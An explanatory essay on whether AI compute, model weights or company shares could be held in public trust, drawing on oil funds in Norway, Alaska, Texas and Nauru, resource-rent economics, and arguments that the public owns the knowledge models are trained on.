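# Holding AI compute and model weights in public trust

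## What would be held, and what a trust is

Holding AI in public trust means that a public body, or a trustee acting for the public, owns some part of advanced artificial intelligence, whether the computers, the trained models, or a share of the income. In June 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to move half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public fund. His office cited the funds of Norway and Alaska as precedents in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had suggested a Public Wealth Fund that spring, as Noema reported in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The company's page for the proposals, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes them as "early and exploratory".

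Norway and Alaska put part of their oil revenue into investments that can outlast the oil, so people born after it runs out can still benefit. Whether a public body can hold advanced AI for future generations in the same way depends first on what it would own, because a chip, a computer file and a company share fare very differently over fifty years.

### Training and running a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make a model in stages. They begin by collecting and cleaning an enormous body of text, images and other examples. They pass these through a neural network, a program made of layers of small, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. When the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is a little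 better. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold whatever the network has learned about grammar, chemistry or what a face looks like.

This first round of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second round uses less computing but substantial human labour to make the raw model good at particular work, for instance by rewarding the answers people prefer. The same experts estimate that a developer starting from scratch now spends hundreds of millions of dollars to build a leading system.

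Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, which "capture what the model has learned" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). To use the model, someone loads the file onto chips and passes a question through the network, which calculates an answer. Each answer takes very little computing compared with training, but the computing must be done again for every question. The amount needed per answer has also been rising, because newer "reasoning" systems work through long intermediate steps before they answer.

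In AI, "compute" means both the specialised chips and the hours of work they do. Running a model takes both compute and weights, so neither is much use alone. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) make this point in *If open source is to win, it must go public* about open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Earlier open-source software ran on an ordinary computer, but open-weight models need substantial data and compute to run and maintain, which only a few actors can supply. A public body that held the weights but no chips could therefore do little with them.

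Compute is also hard to save. Chips can be stored, but people want them for the hours of computing they provide, and leaving a chip idle for an hour today does not add an hour tomorrow. A government therefore can't save chip-hours for later generations the way it can leave oil in the ground.

### The parts of a trust

A trust is an arrangement in which a trustee holds property for the benefit of others, or for a stated purpose, under duties a court can enforce. The Hague Conference on Private International Law traces the form to the common-law tradition in its outline of the *1985 Trusts Convention*, a treaty that tells courts which country's law governs a trust and when to recognise one. The *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*, which put most of that treaty into UK law, describes a founder (lawyers say settlor) who places assets under a trustee's control for a beneficiary or a purpose. The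 title is in the trustee's name, but the assets form a separate fund and are not part of the trustee's own estate.

Suppose a parliament put a national computing centre into trust for the country's residents, present and future. If the trustee went bankrupt, its personal creditors could not seize the machines. If the trustee sold the machines in breach of the terms, the law could allow them to be recovered, though the buyer might also have rights. These protections work well for buildings and machines but poorly for model weights, because ordering a buyer to return a file does nothing about any copies.

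The AI company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already has a trust in its structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up under Delaware law. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the design as the company's outside counsel, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Five voting trustees hold a special class of shares with the power to elect directors, at first one out of five and eventually three, but only a very small financial claim. Unlike most trusts, it has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. The trustees must ensure that the company combines profit with its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

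A purpose cannot sue, so someone else must be able to enforce the trust. The agreement gives that power to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such power for the public. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust's votes do matter, because they let it appoint directors, and when Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. But those votes are nearly all the property the trust has. It holds no model weights or chips, and almost no income, for future generations.

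### Funds, commons and utilities

The oil precedent is usually a sovereign wealth fund rather than a trust. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that holds financial assets for public purposes. In 2008, governments that run such funds agreed on a fuller definition in the International Working Group of Sovereign Wealth Funds' *Santiago Principles*. The money typically comes from commodity exports, budget surpluses, privatisations or a surplus in foreign payments. The definition leaves out traditional state-owned enterprises, so a national computing centre would not normally count. Das, in *Understanding the Santiago Principles*, puts the funds' assets at about 12% of world GDP, up from 3 or 4% when governments drafted the principles.

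The government that owns a sovereign wealth fund stays in charge of it. Under the principles, the government sets the fund's objectives and appoints its governing body, which has a duty to act in the fund's best interests. A trustee's duties, by contrast, come from the terms of the trust and from the law, and the trustee must account for meeting them. The principles are voluntary and subject to each country's own law, so they give citizens no legal claim. A government could in theory write trust-like duties into a fund's statute, but a fund does not have those duties just because it is called a sovereign wealth fund.

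A commons is a resource that a community uses and governs under shared rules. The political scientist Margaret McKean distinguishes common property, which belongs to a specified group whose members share rights and duties, from a resource open to everyone, which has no property rules at all. Many people think of the second kind when they hear the word "commons". The ecologist Garrett Hardin described it in 1968, when he argued that herders on a shared pasture would graze it to ruin. Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics for this work, documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that groups with common property had kept going for centuries. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) extends the idea to AI and proposes that a defined community pool data, compute or models and make its own rules for them.

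The problem with a commons here is who makes the rules. One of Ostrom's principles for a lasting commons is that most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them, which people not yet born cannot do. They can still be beneficiaries of a trust, at least formally, because a trust doesn't require its beneficiaries to vote.

A public utility supplies a service such as water or electricity to everyone in its area on regulated terms. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) proposes running AI this way. The public system would manage heavy demand through scheduling and budgets tied to energy use, and would not charge for each output. A utility owes its duty to its current customers. It maintains its pipes because those customers would notice if it stopped, and later generations benefit largely incidentally.

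### What a public body could own

Machines are the most familiar example of what a trust could hold. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists several programmes that already pool computing with public support, including the National AI Research Resource in the United States, the European Union's EuroHPC and Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure.

A public body could also own weights, by training a model itself or by acquiring one. The BigScience workshop, a research collaboration, is a partial precedent. Garrido-Merchán recounts that it trained an openly licensed language model on publicly granted supercomputers. Public resources supported much of the work, but anyone may download the model, so no one holds it on the public's behalf in any useful sense.

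The Sanders bill concerns shares in AI companies. An ordinary share carries both a claim on profits and a vote, but Anthropic's trust shows that the two can be legally separated.

Last, the public could hold rights against other people's property, such as a right to royalties or a right of access. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that a fraction of the licensing income from discoveries made on state-funded compute should go automatically back to the public machines. This is meant to address the concern that public computing may merely subsidise private science, with the patents and profits going elsewhere. On access, the OpenAI proposals that Noema quotes would promise everyone AI that is "useful, affordable" and respectful of privacy, but not the most powerful models. Such a promise does not tie the holder to any particular model, which may be an advantage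 if models go out of date.

Economists sort goods by two properties that help to compare these holdings with oil. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. In McKean's version, a sheep is both and a lighthouse beam is neither. A fishery is rival, but it is hard to keep people out of one.

| Holding | Rival? | Excludable? |
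|---|---|---|
| Oil in the ground | Yes | Yes |
| A fishery | Yes | Only at high cost |
| Machines (compute) | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | No | Only while secret |
| Company shares | Yes | Yes |
| Royalty rights | Yes | Yes, where courts enforce them |
| Access rights | Yes, when machines are busy | Yes |

Compute belongs in the same category as oil. Garrido-Merchán calls it the most clearly rival layer of AI, and one that is easy to detect, measure and deny to people. Shares and royalties are rights, not goods, and McKean warns that confusing the two leads to bad policy. The money they pay out is rival, because a dividend that goes to the public does not go to anyone else. Access rights are rival because they depend on compute, and every use occupies a chip that somebody else may be waiting for.

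Weights are an unusual kind of good. A million people can run copies of the same file without leaving less for anyone else, and whether the owner can exclude people depends on whether the file has stayed secret. Publishing a model cannot be undone, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes, and a theft could have much the same effect. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Market successes and failures* explains that technology or law can make a good excludable, as copyright does for the information in a book. This account fits weights better than McKean's, which treats the type of a good as a physical fact that people cannot change. Legal protection expires, though, and *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* anticipates that protected models will eventually enter the public domain. Even if the weights stay secret, a rival developer who can only put questions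 to a model can train another model on the answers, a method known as distillation, and reproduce some of the same abilities.

Garrido-Merchán would dispute the unqualified "no" in the table's rivalry column. Following Ostrom and the librarian Charlotte Hess, he argues that weights can still need the protection of a commons, because hosting a model, documenting it and defending its licence all take labour and equipment that can run short. He seems right about the upkeep, but that does not make the file itself rival. A trustee would do better to budget for the upkeep and the file separately.

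### A person born in 2060

Neither property involves time, so compute can look the same as oil in the table. A trust for later generations also needs to consider what a person born in 2060 would receive from each holding.

An oil fund can still benefit someone in 2060, even if the wells are dry by then, because it sells the oil, invests the proceeds in shares and bonds, and pays out part of the return. A well-kept fishery can too, because fish breed. Chips don't renew themselves, and those of 2026 will almost certainly be scrap long before 2060. The trust can provide computing then only if the trustee has kept buying new chips, which requires a source of money.

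Weights could reach 2060 intact, since a file can be copied perfectly. The person might have no use for them by then. If the developer had published them in the meantime, anyone with a copy could pass them on without a trust.

Shares could last as long as the companies do, or longer if the trustee may sell them and buy others, which is roughly how an oil fund continues after the oil runs out. A royalty lasts as long as the underlying right exists and people still pay for it. If the money went back into public machines, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes, it could help pay to replace them.

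Access is probably closest to what most people would mean by a share in AI, but promising it sets nothing aside for later. If a law passed now promised every resident the use of good AI in 2078, the year this person turns eighteen, the people of 2078 would still have to supply the chips and electricity.

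## How resource funds turn oil into lasting wealth

A state with an oil fund collects what an oilfield earns above its costs, invests it, and withdraws each year roughly what the investments earn. Norway has done this for thirty years. Nauru, a Pacific island, also saved part of its mining income but lost nearly all of those savings.

### Rent

Resource rent is what a resource earns above the full cost of producing it, including a normal return on capital, which is the profit investors could have made elsewhere. If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $40 to find, pump and ship, including that return, the other $30 is rent. The company would have produced the barrel for $40, so a government can take most of the $30 without stopping production.

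Harold Hotelling, an American economist and statistician, published the classic account of this surplus in 1931. He began from the idea that oil in the ground is an asset like money in the bank, as the teaching page *Hotelling's Theorem* explains. An owner who sells a barrel today gives up the chance to sell it next year. At 3% interest, $30 of rent in the bank becomes $30.90 after a year. Owners who expect next year's rent to be higher than that will leave their oil where it is, which pushes up today's price. If they expect less, they hurry to sell and today's price falls. The market settles only when owners expect the rent on a barrel to grow at the rate of interest:

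rent next year = (1 + interest rate) × rent this year

Economists call this scarcity rent. It would exist even if every barrel cost the same to produce, because the number of barrels is limited.

Real prices have not followed the formula closely, partly because producers start with the oil that is cheapest to extract. *On the empirical significance of the Hotelling rule* (2009), a review of the evidence, explains that extraction costs then rise, so scarcity rent grows more slowly than the rate of interest and may eventually fall. On this account, rising costs limit production before the oil runs out. In 2011, the economists Rob Hart and Daniel Spiro questioned whether scarcity rent makes up much of the price of oil or coal. Giberson, in *Hotelling Takedown*, took their paper as a sign that Hotelling's rule matters little in practice.

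Oil still earns large rents, so much of the surplus must come from elsewhere. Some comes from differences in cost between fields. If the price has to cover costs of $70 a barrel at a difficult field, the owner of a field with costs of $20 earns $50 on each barrel. Producers who agree to restrict supply can raise the price further. A treasury can tax all these rents in the same way, so an oil fund doesn't depend on Hotelling being right. A government that left its oil in the ground because it expected the rent to grow at the rate of interest would be taking more of a risk.

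### Collecting it

In Norway, the *Act 29 November 1996 No. 72 relating to petroleum activities* (1996) gives the state "the proprietary right to subsea petroleum deposits". Companies drill under licence, and the state has to decide how to charge them.

A royalty takes a share of the oil's sale value, regardless of what the oil cost to produce. Officials can check it easily, but it can stop a project that is barely profitable. With a 20% royalty, a company pays $14 on a $70 barrel. If its costs are $60 a barrel, a profit of $10 becomes a loss of $4, and the company leaves the oil in the ground. A tax on profit avoids this because it applies only to what remains after costs.

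Norway relies mainly on profit taxes. According to *The government's revenues*, a page on the official information site Norskpetroleum, oil companies pay the ordinary company tax of 22% and then a special tax of 71.8% on what is left, so the state takes 78 kroner of each extra 100 kroner of profit.

Norskpetroleum's *Fundamental regulatory principles* explains how the special tax avoids driving companies away despite its high rate. Since 2022 companies have deducted their investments immediately, and the state refunds the tax value of any losses. Suppose a company invests 100 kroner and later gets back 110. Under the special tax alone, the state in effect bears 71.8 kroner of the cost and takes 79 kroner of the proceeds. The company puts in 28.2 kroner and receives 31, the same 10% return it would have made without the tax.

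The state also owns stakes in many oil and gas fields, paying its share of the costs and taking its share of the income, and it holds 67% of the oil company Equinor. For 2026 the authorities expected a net 521 billion kroner from petroleum, including 292 billion from taxes on the companies, 193 billion from the direct stakes and 26 billion from Equinor's dividend.

### Hartwick's rule

Collecting the rent does nothing for later generations if the government spends it all. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources* (1977), the economist John Hartwick proposed that a society invest all the rent from a depleting resource in other capital, such as machines. Under certain conditions, its consumption then need never fall.

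In the model behind the rule, an economy makes a single product from machines, minerals and labour. Output follows what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

Q = K^a × M^b × L^(1−a−b)

Q is output, K is the stock of machines, M is the minerals used in a year, and L is labour. The exponent a is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines grows by 1%, and b is the same for minerals. With competitive prices, mineral rent equals a share b of output. If b is 0.1, society invests this rent, a tenth of its output, and consumes the rest. Each year it uses fewer minerals, but the added machines keep output constant. Hartwick showed that consumption per person then stays constant too, provided the economy is on an efficient path, meaning that nobody could consume more at one date without someone consuming less at another.

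Hartwick assumed that machines do not depreciate, but AI chips do, so society must pay for replacements before it can count any saving as new investment. *Investing Returns from Depleting Renewable Resource Stocks and Intergenerational Equity* (Hartwick 1978) includes the condition that technology and population stay constant. *Population Growth, Technical Progress, Intergenerational Equity and the Investment of Resource Rents* (Hartwick 1977) shows that a growing population needs technical progress to match. The economist Robert Solow had also found in 1974 that a must be larger than b, or consumption will eventually fall however much people invest.

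Many ecological economists reject the idea that machines can substitute for nature. In a Cobb-Douglas model of the economy, people can get by on ever smaller amounts of minerals by adding machines, but a bigger fishing fleet is no use once the fish are gone. This objection seems strong for the world as a whole. It is weaker for a single country that sells its oil, because it can use its investment income to buy oil, or anything else, from abroad.

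A country could invest every dollar of this year's measured rent and still consume more than it can sustain. If people are using up a mineral too fast, its market price may be too low, and the rent that statisticians measure will then be too low as well.

### A field that lasts twenty years

Suppose a field yields $10 billion of rent a year for 20 years, after inflation, and savings earn a real return of 3%. A payment in ten years' time is worth less than the same payment now, because money in hand could earn 3% in the meantime. Allowing for this, the whole stream has a present value of

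$10bn × (1 − 1.03^−20) / 0.03 ≈ $149bn

A fund of $149 billion earning 3% can pay out about $4.5 billion a year forever. The country can build that fund in 20 years if it spends $4.5 billion of the oil income each year, saves the other $5.5 billion and reinvests everything its savings earn. The fund's returns then replace the oil income.

Other policies would share out the same oil quite differently.

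| Policy | Spending in year 1 | Spending in year 20 | Yearly spending from year 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend all the rent | $10bn | $10bn | Nothing |
| Save a quarter of the rent, spend the rest and the returns | $7.5bn | $8.9bn | $1.5bn |
| Spend a constant amount | $4.5bn | $4.5bn | $4.5bn |
| Save all the rent, spend only the returns | Nothing | $5.7bn | $6bn |

The last row applies Hartwick's rule literally, which makes this country save more than it needs to keep spending level. In the first year the country sells $10 billion of oil, but the value of what remains in the ground falls by only $5.5 billion, because every later sale is now a year closer and therefore worth more today. Saving $5.5 billion is therefore enough to keep the country's total wealth constant. Hartwick's model describes an economy that uses its own minerals, whereas this country sells its oil to foreigners and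 earns a fixed return on the money.

All these figures depend on the rate of return. At 2% the same field supports $3.3 billion a year forever, and at 4% it supports $5.4 billion.

### Norway

Norway's policy is close to the last row of the table. The state must pay its entire net cash flow from petroleum into the Government Pension Fund Global, and only parliament can authorise a withdrawal, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework* (2022). Under a guideline in place since 2001, withdrawals should, over time, match the fund's expected real return. The ministry first estimated that return at 4% and cut the estimate to 3% in 2017. Oil still in the ground does not count towards the limit, so spending starts low and peaks when the oil era is over, according to the Gulf Research Blog. Early governments reduced this delay somewhat by withdrawing more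 than 4%.

The fund held 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) by NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster. Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026) gives the value as about $2.3 trillion. Most of the money came from investment returns rather than directly from oil. By June, the state had paid in 5,598 billion kroner, net of withdrawals, and investments had earned 15,210 billion, according to the half-year accounts in *The investments* by Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the central bank that runs the fund. The fund's real return since 1998 has averaged 4.51% a year after costs, well above the 3% guideline.

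The managers must invest all of the fund's money outside Norway. This spreads the risk. The fund now owns part of about 7,100 companies, with its stake capped at 10% in almost all of them, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Current market value*. Investing abroad also protects Norway's economy. When a government spends a lot of oil money at home, wages and the exchange rate tend to rise, and other exporters lose business. Economists call this Dutch disease, after what natural gas did to manufacturing in the Netherlands.

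Dutch disease is part of what people mean by the resource curse, the tendency of many resource-rich countries to do worse than their wealth would suggest. The Norwegian government's *Background* describes short booms followed by hard adjustments as revenue declines. Swings in the oil price can do damage even before revenue declines, and ERF (2018), a policy brief on Norway's experience from the Economic Research Forum, recommends a spending rule partly for this reason. Some political scientists add that a government funded by oil has less need to tax its citizens and therefore to answer to them. Norway shows that the curse can be avoided. However, a poor country may do more for future generations by building schools and power lines than by buying foreign shares.

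The percentage is a guideline, and its success depends on parliament's restraint, which parliament has mostly shown so far. The 2027 budget proposal would spend 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). Staying below 3% in ordinary years is deliberate. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* estimates that spending 2.7% in normal times averages 3% in the long run, because governments will spend more in recessions and adjust spending only gradually when the fund falls.

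A large fund can leave a country exposed to financial markets, and Norway now depends much more on them than on its remaining oil. By the ministry's figures, fund money pays for more than a quarter of government spending, so a long slump in share prices would put pressure on ordinary public services. The fund lost about a tenth of its value between February and April 2025 before recovering. In the 2026 budget, the state expected to withdraw 452 billion kroner from the fund and deposit 521 billion from petroleum, for a net deposit of only 69 billion.

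### Alaska and Texas

Alaskans wrote their fund into the state constitution in 1976. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties goes into the principal, which the state may invest but not spend. Investment earnings go into a separate reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority vote. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC), which manages the money, quotes the statutory aim of benefiting "all generations of Alaskans". In September 2026, APFC reported that the fund had held $91.9 billion at the end of June. About $74 billion was principal, including unrealised gains, and about $18 billion was in the reserve.

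The Alaska Permanent Fund has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. The original plan gave more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court struck it down, so the state has paid residents equal amounts. Between 1977 and early 2026 the fund earned $114.5 billion and distributed $51.4 billion of it through dividends and state services, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's mid-year review (2026).

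In 2016, when low oil prices left the state short of money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the funding for that year's dividend. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law already required the full payment. Alaska's supreme court ruled against them in 2017. The 1976 amendment lets the state set mineral income aside in the principal, but the court held that the amendment does not exempt the fund's earnings from the ordinary budget process. The legislature must therefore appropriate money for the dividend each year, and the governor can veto it.

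A year later the legislature also began to pay for state services from the fund, under a statute that limits the yearly draw to 5% of the fund's average market value. Dividends and services now compete for the same money. Residents received $3,284 each in 2022, including a one-off payment for energy costs, and $1,000 in 2025. Supporters of the dividend argue that it gives every voter a reason to protect the fund. This seems true of the principal, but the dividend also gives voters a reason to demand larger payments from the reserve.

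Five per cent is a demanding rate because the fund has to earn that much plus inflation to keep its value. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings*, which covers the results for the year to June 2023, reports that the fund had failed to do so for five years. The constitution protects the principal's dollar amount, but inflation can still reduce its buying power unless the legislature adds money to it.

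Texas has a much older fund that began with land. The state's 1876 constitution set aside public land for a Permanent University Fund, and most of that land was dry West Texas ranchland of little value. In 1923 drillers struck oil there. Royalties have gone into the fund ever since, and its investments support the University of Texas and Texas A&M systems. Because the state had reserved the land for the universities before anyone knew it held oil, it didn't have to take the oil from a private owner later.

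### Nauru

Nauru is an island of about 21 square kilometres that once had some of the world's richest phosphate, a rock used to make fertiliser. After independence in 1968, the country took over the mining from a commission run by Australia, Britain and New Zealand. For a time its income per person was among the highest in the world. The government charged no income tax, and it paid part of the phosphate money into a trust for the years after the mines closed.

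By the early 2000s, most of Nauru's easily mined phosphate and most of the trust's wealth were gone. In 2004, receivers acting for a lender took control of the trust's Australian properties, including Nauru House, an office tower in Melbourne. Nauru had made some foolish investments, which people often emphasize when they tell this story. It backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks, and it lost money to a fraud involving worthless bank notes.

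Overspending probably did more damage. As mining income fell, the government kept up its spending, ran an expensive airline and borrowed against the trust's property. Overspending can empty a fund even if every investment performs as expected. A fund that earns 3% a year and pays out a tenth of its starting value each year runs out after about twelve years.

Weak control allowed both problems to continue. A small group of politicians influenced both the trust and the budget, and the public saw little of the accounts. Better control might have exposed the losses and the borrowing while there was still money to save, though it would not have guaranteed good investments. Nauru started a new trust fund in 2015 with foreign donors, who help oversee it, and the rules prevent withdrawals during a long initial period.

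### What the mechanism relies on

The case for saving a country's resource income depends on that income being temporary. Oil income is temporary because the stock is finite. Norway has produced about half of its estimated recoverable petroleum, and ministers know that the income will end even if they can't say when. A country with a well-managed fishery, by contrast, could reasonably spend all its fishing income every year. Income can also be temporary for reasons other than a resource running out.

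Geology also determines much of the rent from oil, because some fields are cheaper to produce than others. A field cannot move to a country with lower taxes, so Norway can take 78% of the profit and companies will still produce the oil, provided they can recover their costs. Finding and developing a field takes skill and money, so geology never accounts for all of the rent. Taxing profits that companies create by inventing things is riskier, because the tax may discourage invention and leave less profit to tax.

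State ownership of Norway's offshore oil was clear before most of the money arrived. Companies drilled under licences from the state, so the government could argue with them about how much they owed without first having to establish that they owed the public anything.

Finally, the fund needs something durable to buy with the proceeds. Shares in thousands of companies are close to durable, since a company normally pays to replace its worn-out machinery before it counts a profit. If Norway had bought drilling rigs instead, it would have had to keep paying to replace them.

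## On what ground the public could claim AI

Norway owned its offshore oil before any company pumped it. Private companies built most of the leading AI models, largely with their investors' money, and no law makes the public their owner. A government can tax these companies as it taxes other businesses, without owning anything. But supporters of a public trust usually believe that the companies owe more than ordinary tax, much as a driller owes a royalty to whoever owns the field. To justify that claim, they need to explain what the public already owned.

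### The argument from collective knowledge

The most common answer is that the public owned the knowledge that went into the models. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI models draw their economic value from what people have written, drawn, composed and coded over many generations.
2. This body of knowledge is a public resource.
3. When a public resource generates wealth, the public should have a share of it.
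4. Therefore the public should have a share of the wealth that AI generates.

The opening findings of the Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), follow this pattern closely. They list books, songs, computer code, research and conversations among the sources of AI's value, and accuse a few "oligarchs" of having "essentially stolen" creative work. They also class AI itself as a public resource, which does not follow from the premises. Using steel from a public mine does not make a car public property, though the mine's owner may have a claim for the ore. The bill's remedy of transferring company shares might not survive a constitutional challenge.

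Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, and three colleagues start from similar premises in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* but conclude that people should have access to AI, not a share of its income. Large models could not exist without text and images that the public produced. Knowledge already returns to the public by law when patents and copyrights expire, and public libraries lend books to people who could not buy them. On this view, a company that offers its models only to those who can pay is privatising the benefit of something the public made.

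Another argument is that people need AI, because schools, employers and public offices increasingly expect them to use it, and those without it fall behind. Someone who can afford a premium service may even outperform someone who spent years learning the relevant skill. The European Union's AI Act gives residents no right to AI services. A UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics calls for equitable access, but it does not bind governments.

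In the proposal, "intergenerational" mostly concerns energy. Crowcroft and colleagues fear that unlimited use of AI would damage the living conditions of later generations, so the right of access they propose would come with limits on consumption. To illustrate the possible demand, they imagine 1.47 billion smartphones each sending 60 AI requests a second at peak times, or about 5.3 trillion requests a minute. That rate is very high for one phone, so this is hardly a forecast. Later generations would get some protection from AI's side effects and a legal right to whatever AI exists in their time.

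The argument from need seems to support public access better than the argument from knowledge does. A child whose family has never published anything may need an AI tutor as much as a novelist's child does, and would need it just as much if developers had paid for all their training data. But need does not support a claim to dividends, so anyone who wants a share of the income still has to rely on the argument from knowledge.

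### Objections to a share

Oil funds compensate later generations for oil they can no longer sell, whereas training a model on a book does not use up the book. Andrew Leahey, a tax attorney who proposes an AI tax modelled on Alaska's oil tax, writes that models consume the knowledge they extract, but qualifies this with "for lack of a better term". If nobody loses the knowledge, the public is claiming part of a gain, which is harder to justify than compensation for damage.

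Almost every business gains from public knowledge. Leahey contrasts Google's Gemini models with Windows, which Microsoft wrote without using the collected works of Stephen King or code from millions of projects. But the programmers of Windows had learned from published computer science, and few people think those programmers owe the public a dividend for it. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) draw a clearer distinction in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, noting that a model can compete with the people whose work it was trained on. Customers who might have hired an artist can use an image generator that a company trained on artists' pictures, and the company keeps the fees. This is a good reason to compensate artists, but a weaker reason to pay everybody.

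Some creators already have a legal claim. In 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The company settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to be shared between authors and publishers. An additional public claim would have to cover what such payments don't, such as out-of-copyright works and the forum posts and everyday language that nobody is likely to sue over.

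Developers also add chips, electricity and skilled work. A language model needs both text and chips to be worth anything, so showing that text is essential does not settle its share. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives each input the average of what it adds over every order in which the inputs could arrive. Suppose a model earns $10 billion and needs both text and chips. Whichever arrives second adds the whole $10 billion, so each gets credit for $5 billion. Counting text, chips, electricity and engineering as four separate inputs would give text only $2.5 billion. The result depends on how one groups the inputs, and no fact about AI determines the right grouping.

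Defenders of the claim can reply that developers pay for chips and engineers but get most of their text for almost nothing. Chan and colleagues conclude that part of what developers earn is rent, because other people bore the cost of producing the data. But if every developer can collect the same web pages for free, those pages give none of them an advantage, and competition should lower prices for users. The large profits would then come from things that rivals lack, such as chips, skilled staff or private data. Developers could still earn rent from free text if only a few companies can afford to exploit it, which Chan and colleagues believe is the case.

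The contributors also live all over the world. The U.S. Senate bill attributes AI's value to all of humanity but provides for payments to "the American people". A country that claims a share because its people contributed should accept that people in other countries did too.

Contribution is also an awkward ground for later generations' claims, since a person born in 2060 wrote none of the training text. Later generations have a better claim as heirs. Each generation inherits knowledge from the one before and could have a duty to pass on some of what it earned from that inheritance. But everyone is an heir to human knowledge, so this argument fits a national fund even less well than the argument from contribution does.

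### Charging for the input

Chan and colleagues propose charging developers for training data through a national data trust, whose trustees would manage the data on the public's behalf. The trust would collect web pages, obtain user data from companies such as Google and Meta, and gather the ratings that paid workers give to models' answers. Commercial developers would license the collection for a percentage of their revenue. Some of the money could go to the people whose work the models draw on, as a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs goes to artists. The payments would grow if models replaced more human work and earned more revenue.

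A state can keep an unlicensed driller off its oilfield. The data trust could not keep developers off the web, and Chan and colleagues consider it infeasible to ban scraping, the automated copying of web pages. Their plan depends on developers promising to use only the trust's data, and on three technical checks that they have kept the promise:

- The trust would plant secret pairs of phrases in the data. A model that had trained on the data should respond to the first phrase with the second, and other models should not.
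- The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training. The trust would repeat some of the training between two copies to see whether its own data produced the same weights.
- The trust would confirm that the model on sale is the one it had checked, for instance by having the company that rents out the chips compare the files.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether anyone can plant phrases that developers could neither detect nor dilute, and that nobody had proved the second check secure. A developer that runs its models on its own machines and keeps the weights private could also switch models unnoticed.

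The trust would also lose bargaining power if models could produce good training data themselves, so Chan and colleagues suggested that it might be best to set the trust up early. Developers have since come to rely much more on machine-generated text and on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the trust would probably have less bargaining power today. Developers would also have to pay its charge, like any royalty, even when they were making a loss.

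Leahey would instead tax the models, much as Alaska charges companies a severance tax on the oil they take out of the ground. Leahey treats each parameter of a model (roughly, each number in its weights) as a small amount of knowledge that the developer has extracted. The tax would start at millionths or billionths of a penny per parameter, and Leahey expects it to raise tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from each large model.

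The arithmetic is wrong. At a millionth of a penny per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would owe $10,000. To raise $10 million from it, the government would have to charge a thousandth of a penny per parameter, a thousand times more. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of what a model has learned. A developer can train a smaller model for longer on more text, so that it learns more than a larger one but is taxed less.

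A profit tax like Norway's would avoid these problems, because nobody would have to work out how much of the rent came from public knowledge. But the argument from collective knowledge would then only help explain why AI companies should pay a higher rate than other businesses, not what that rate should be.

### Whether public knowledge can run down

Copying does not use up what people have already written, but people may stop adding to it. Public knowledge is more like a fishery than an oilfield because it lasts only if it is replenished. In 2023 Chan and colleagues predicted that AI could interfere with this replenishment in two ways. People who get an answer from a chatbot need not visit the site it came from, so the site loses advertising income and possible contributors. Cheap machine-written text could also make good contributions harder to find.

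The first effect is visible at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Users posted about 109,000 questions in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. They posted about 26,000 in December 2024 and a few thousand a month by the end of 2025. The site had been declining for years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot account for the whole fall.

To isolate ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow, the researchers Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. They estimated that ChatGPT had reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about a quarter within six months. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the average quality of posts changed little, so the site was losing more than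 simple or repeated questions.

Wikipedia has held up better. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen about 8% in a year, and warned that fewer visitors could mean fewer volunteers and donors. The number of people editing has changed much less.

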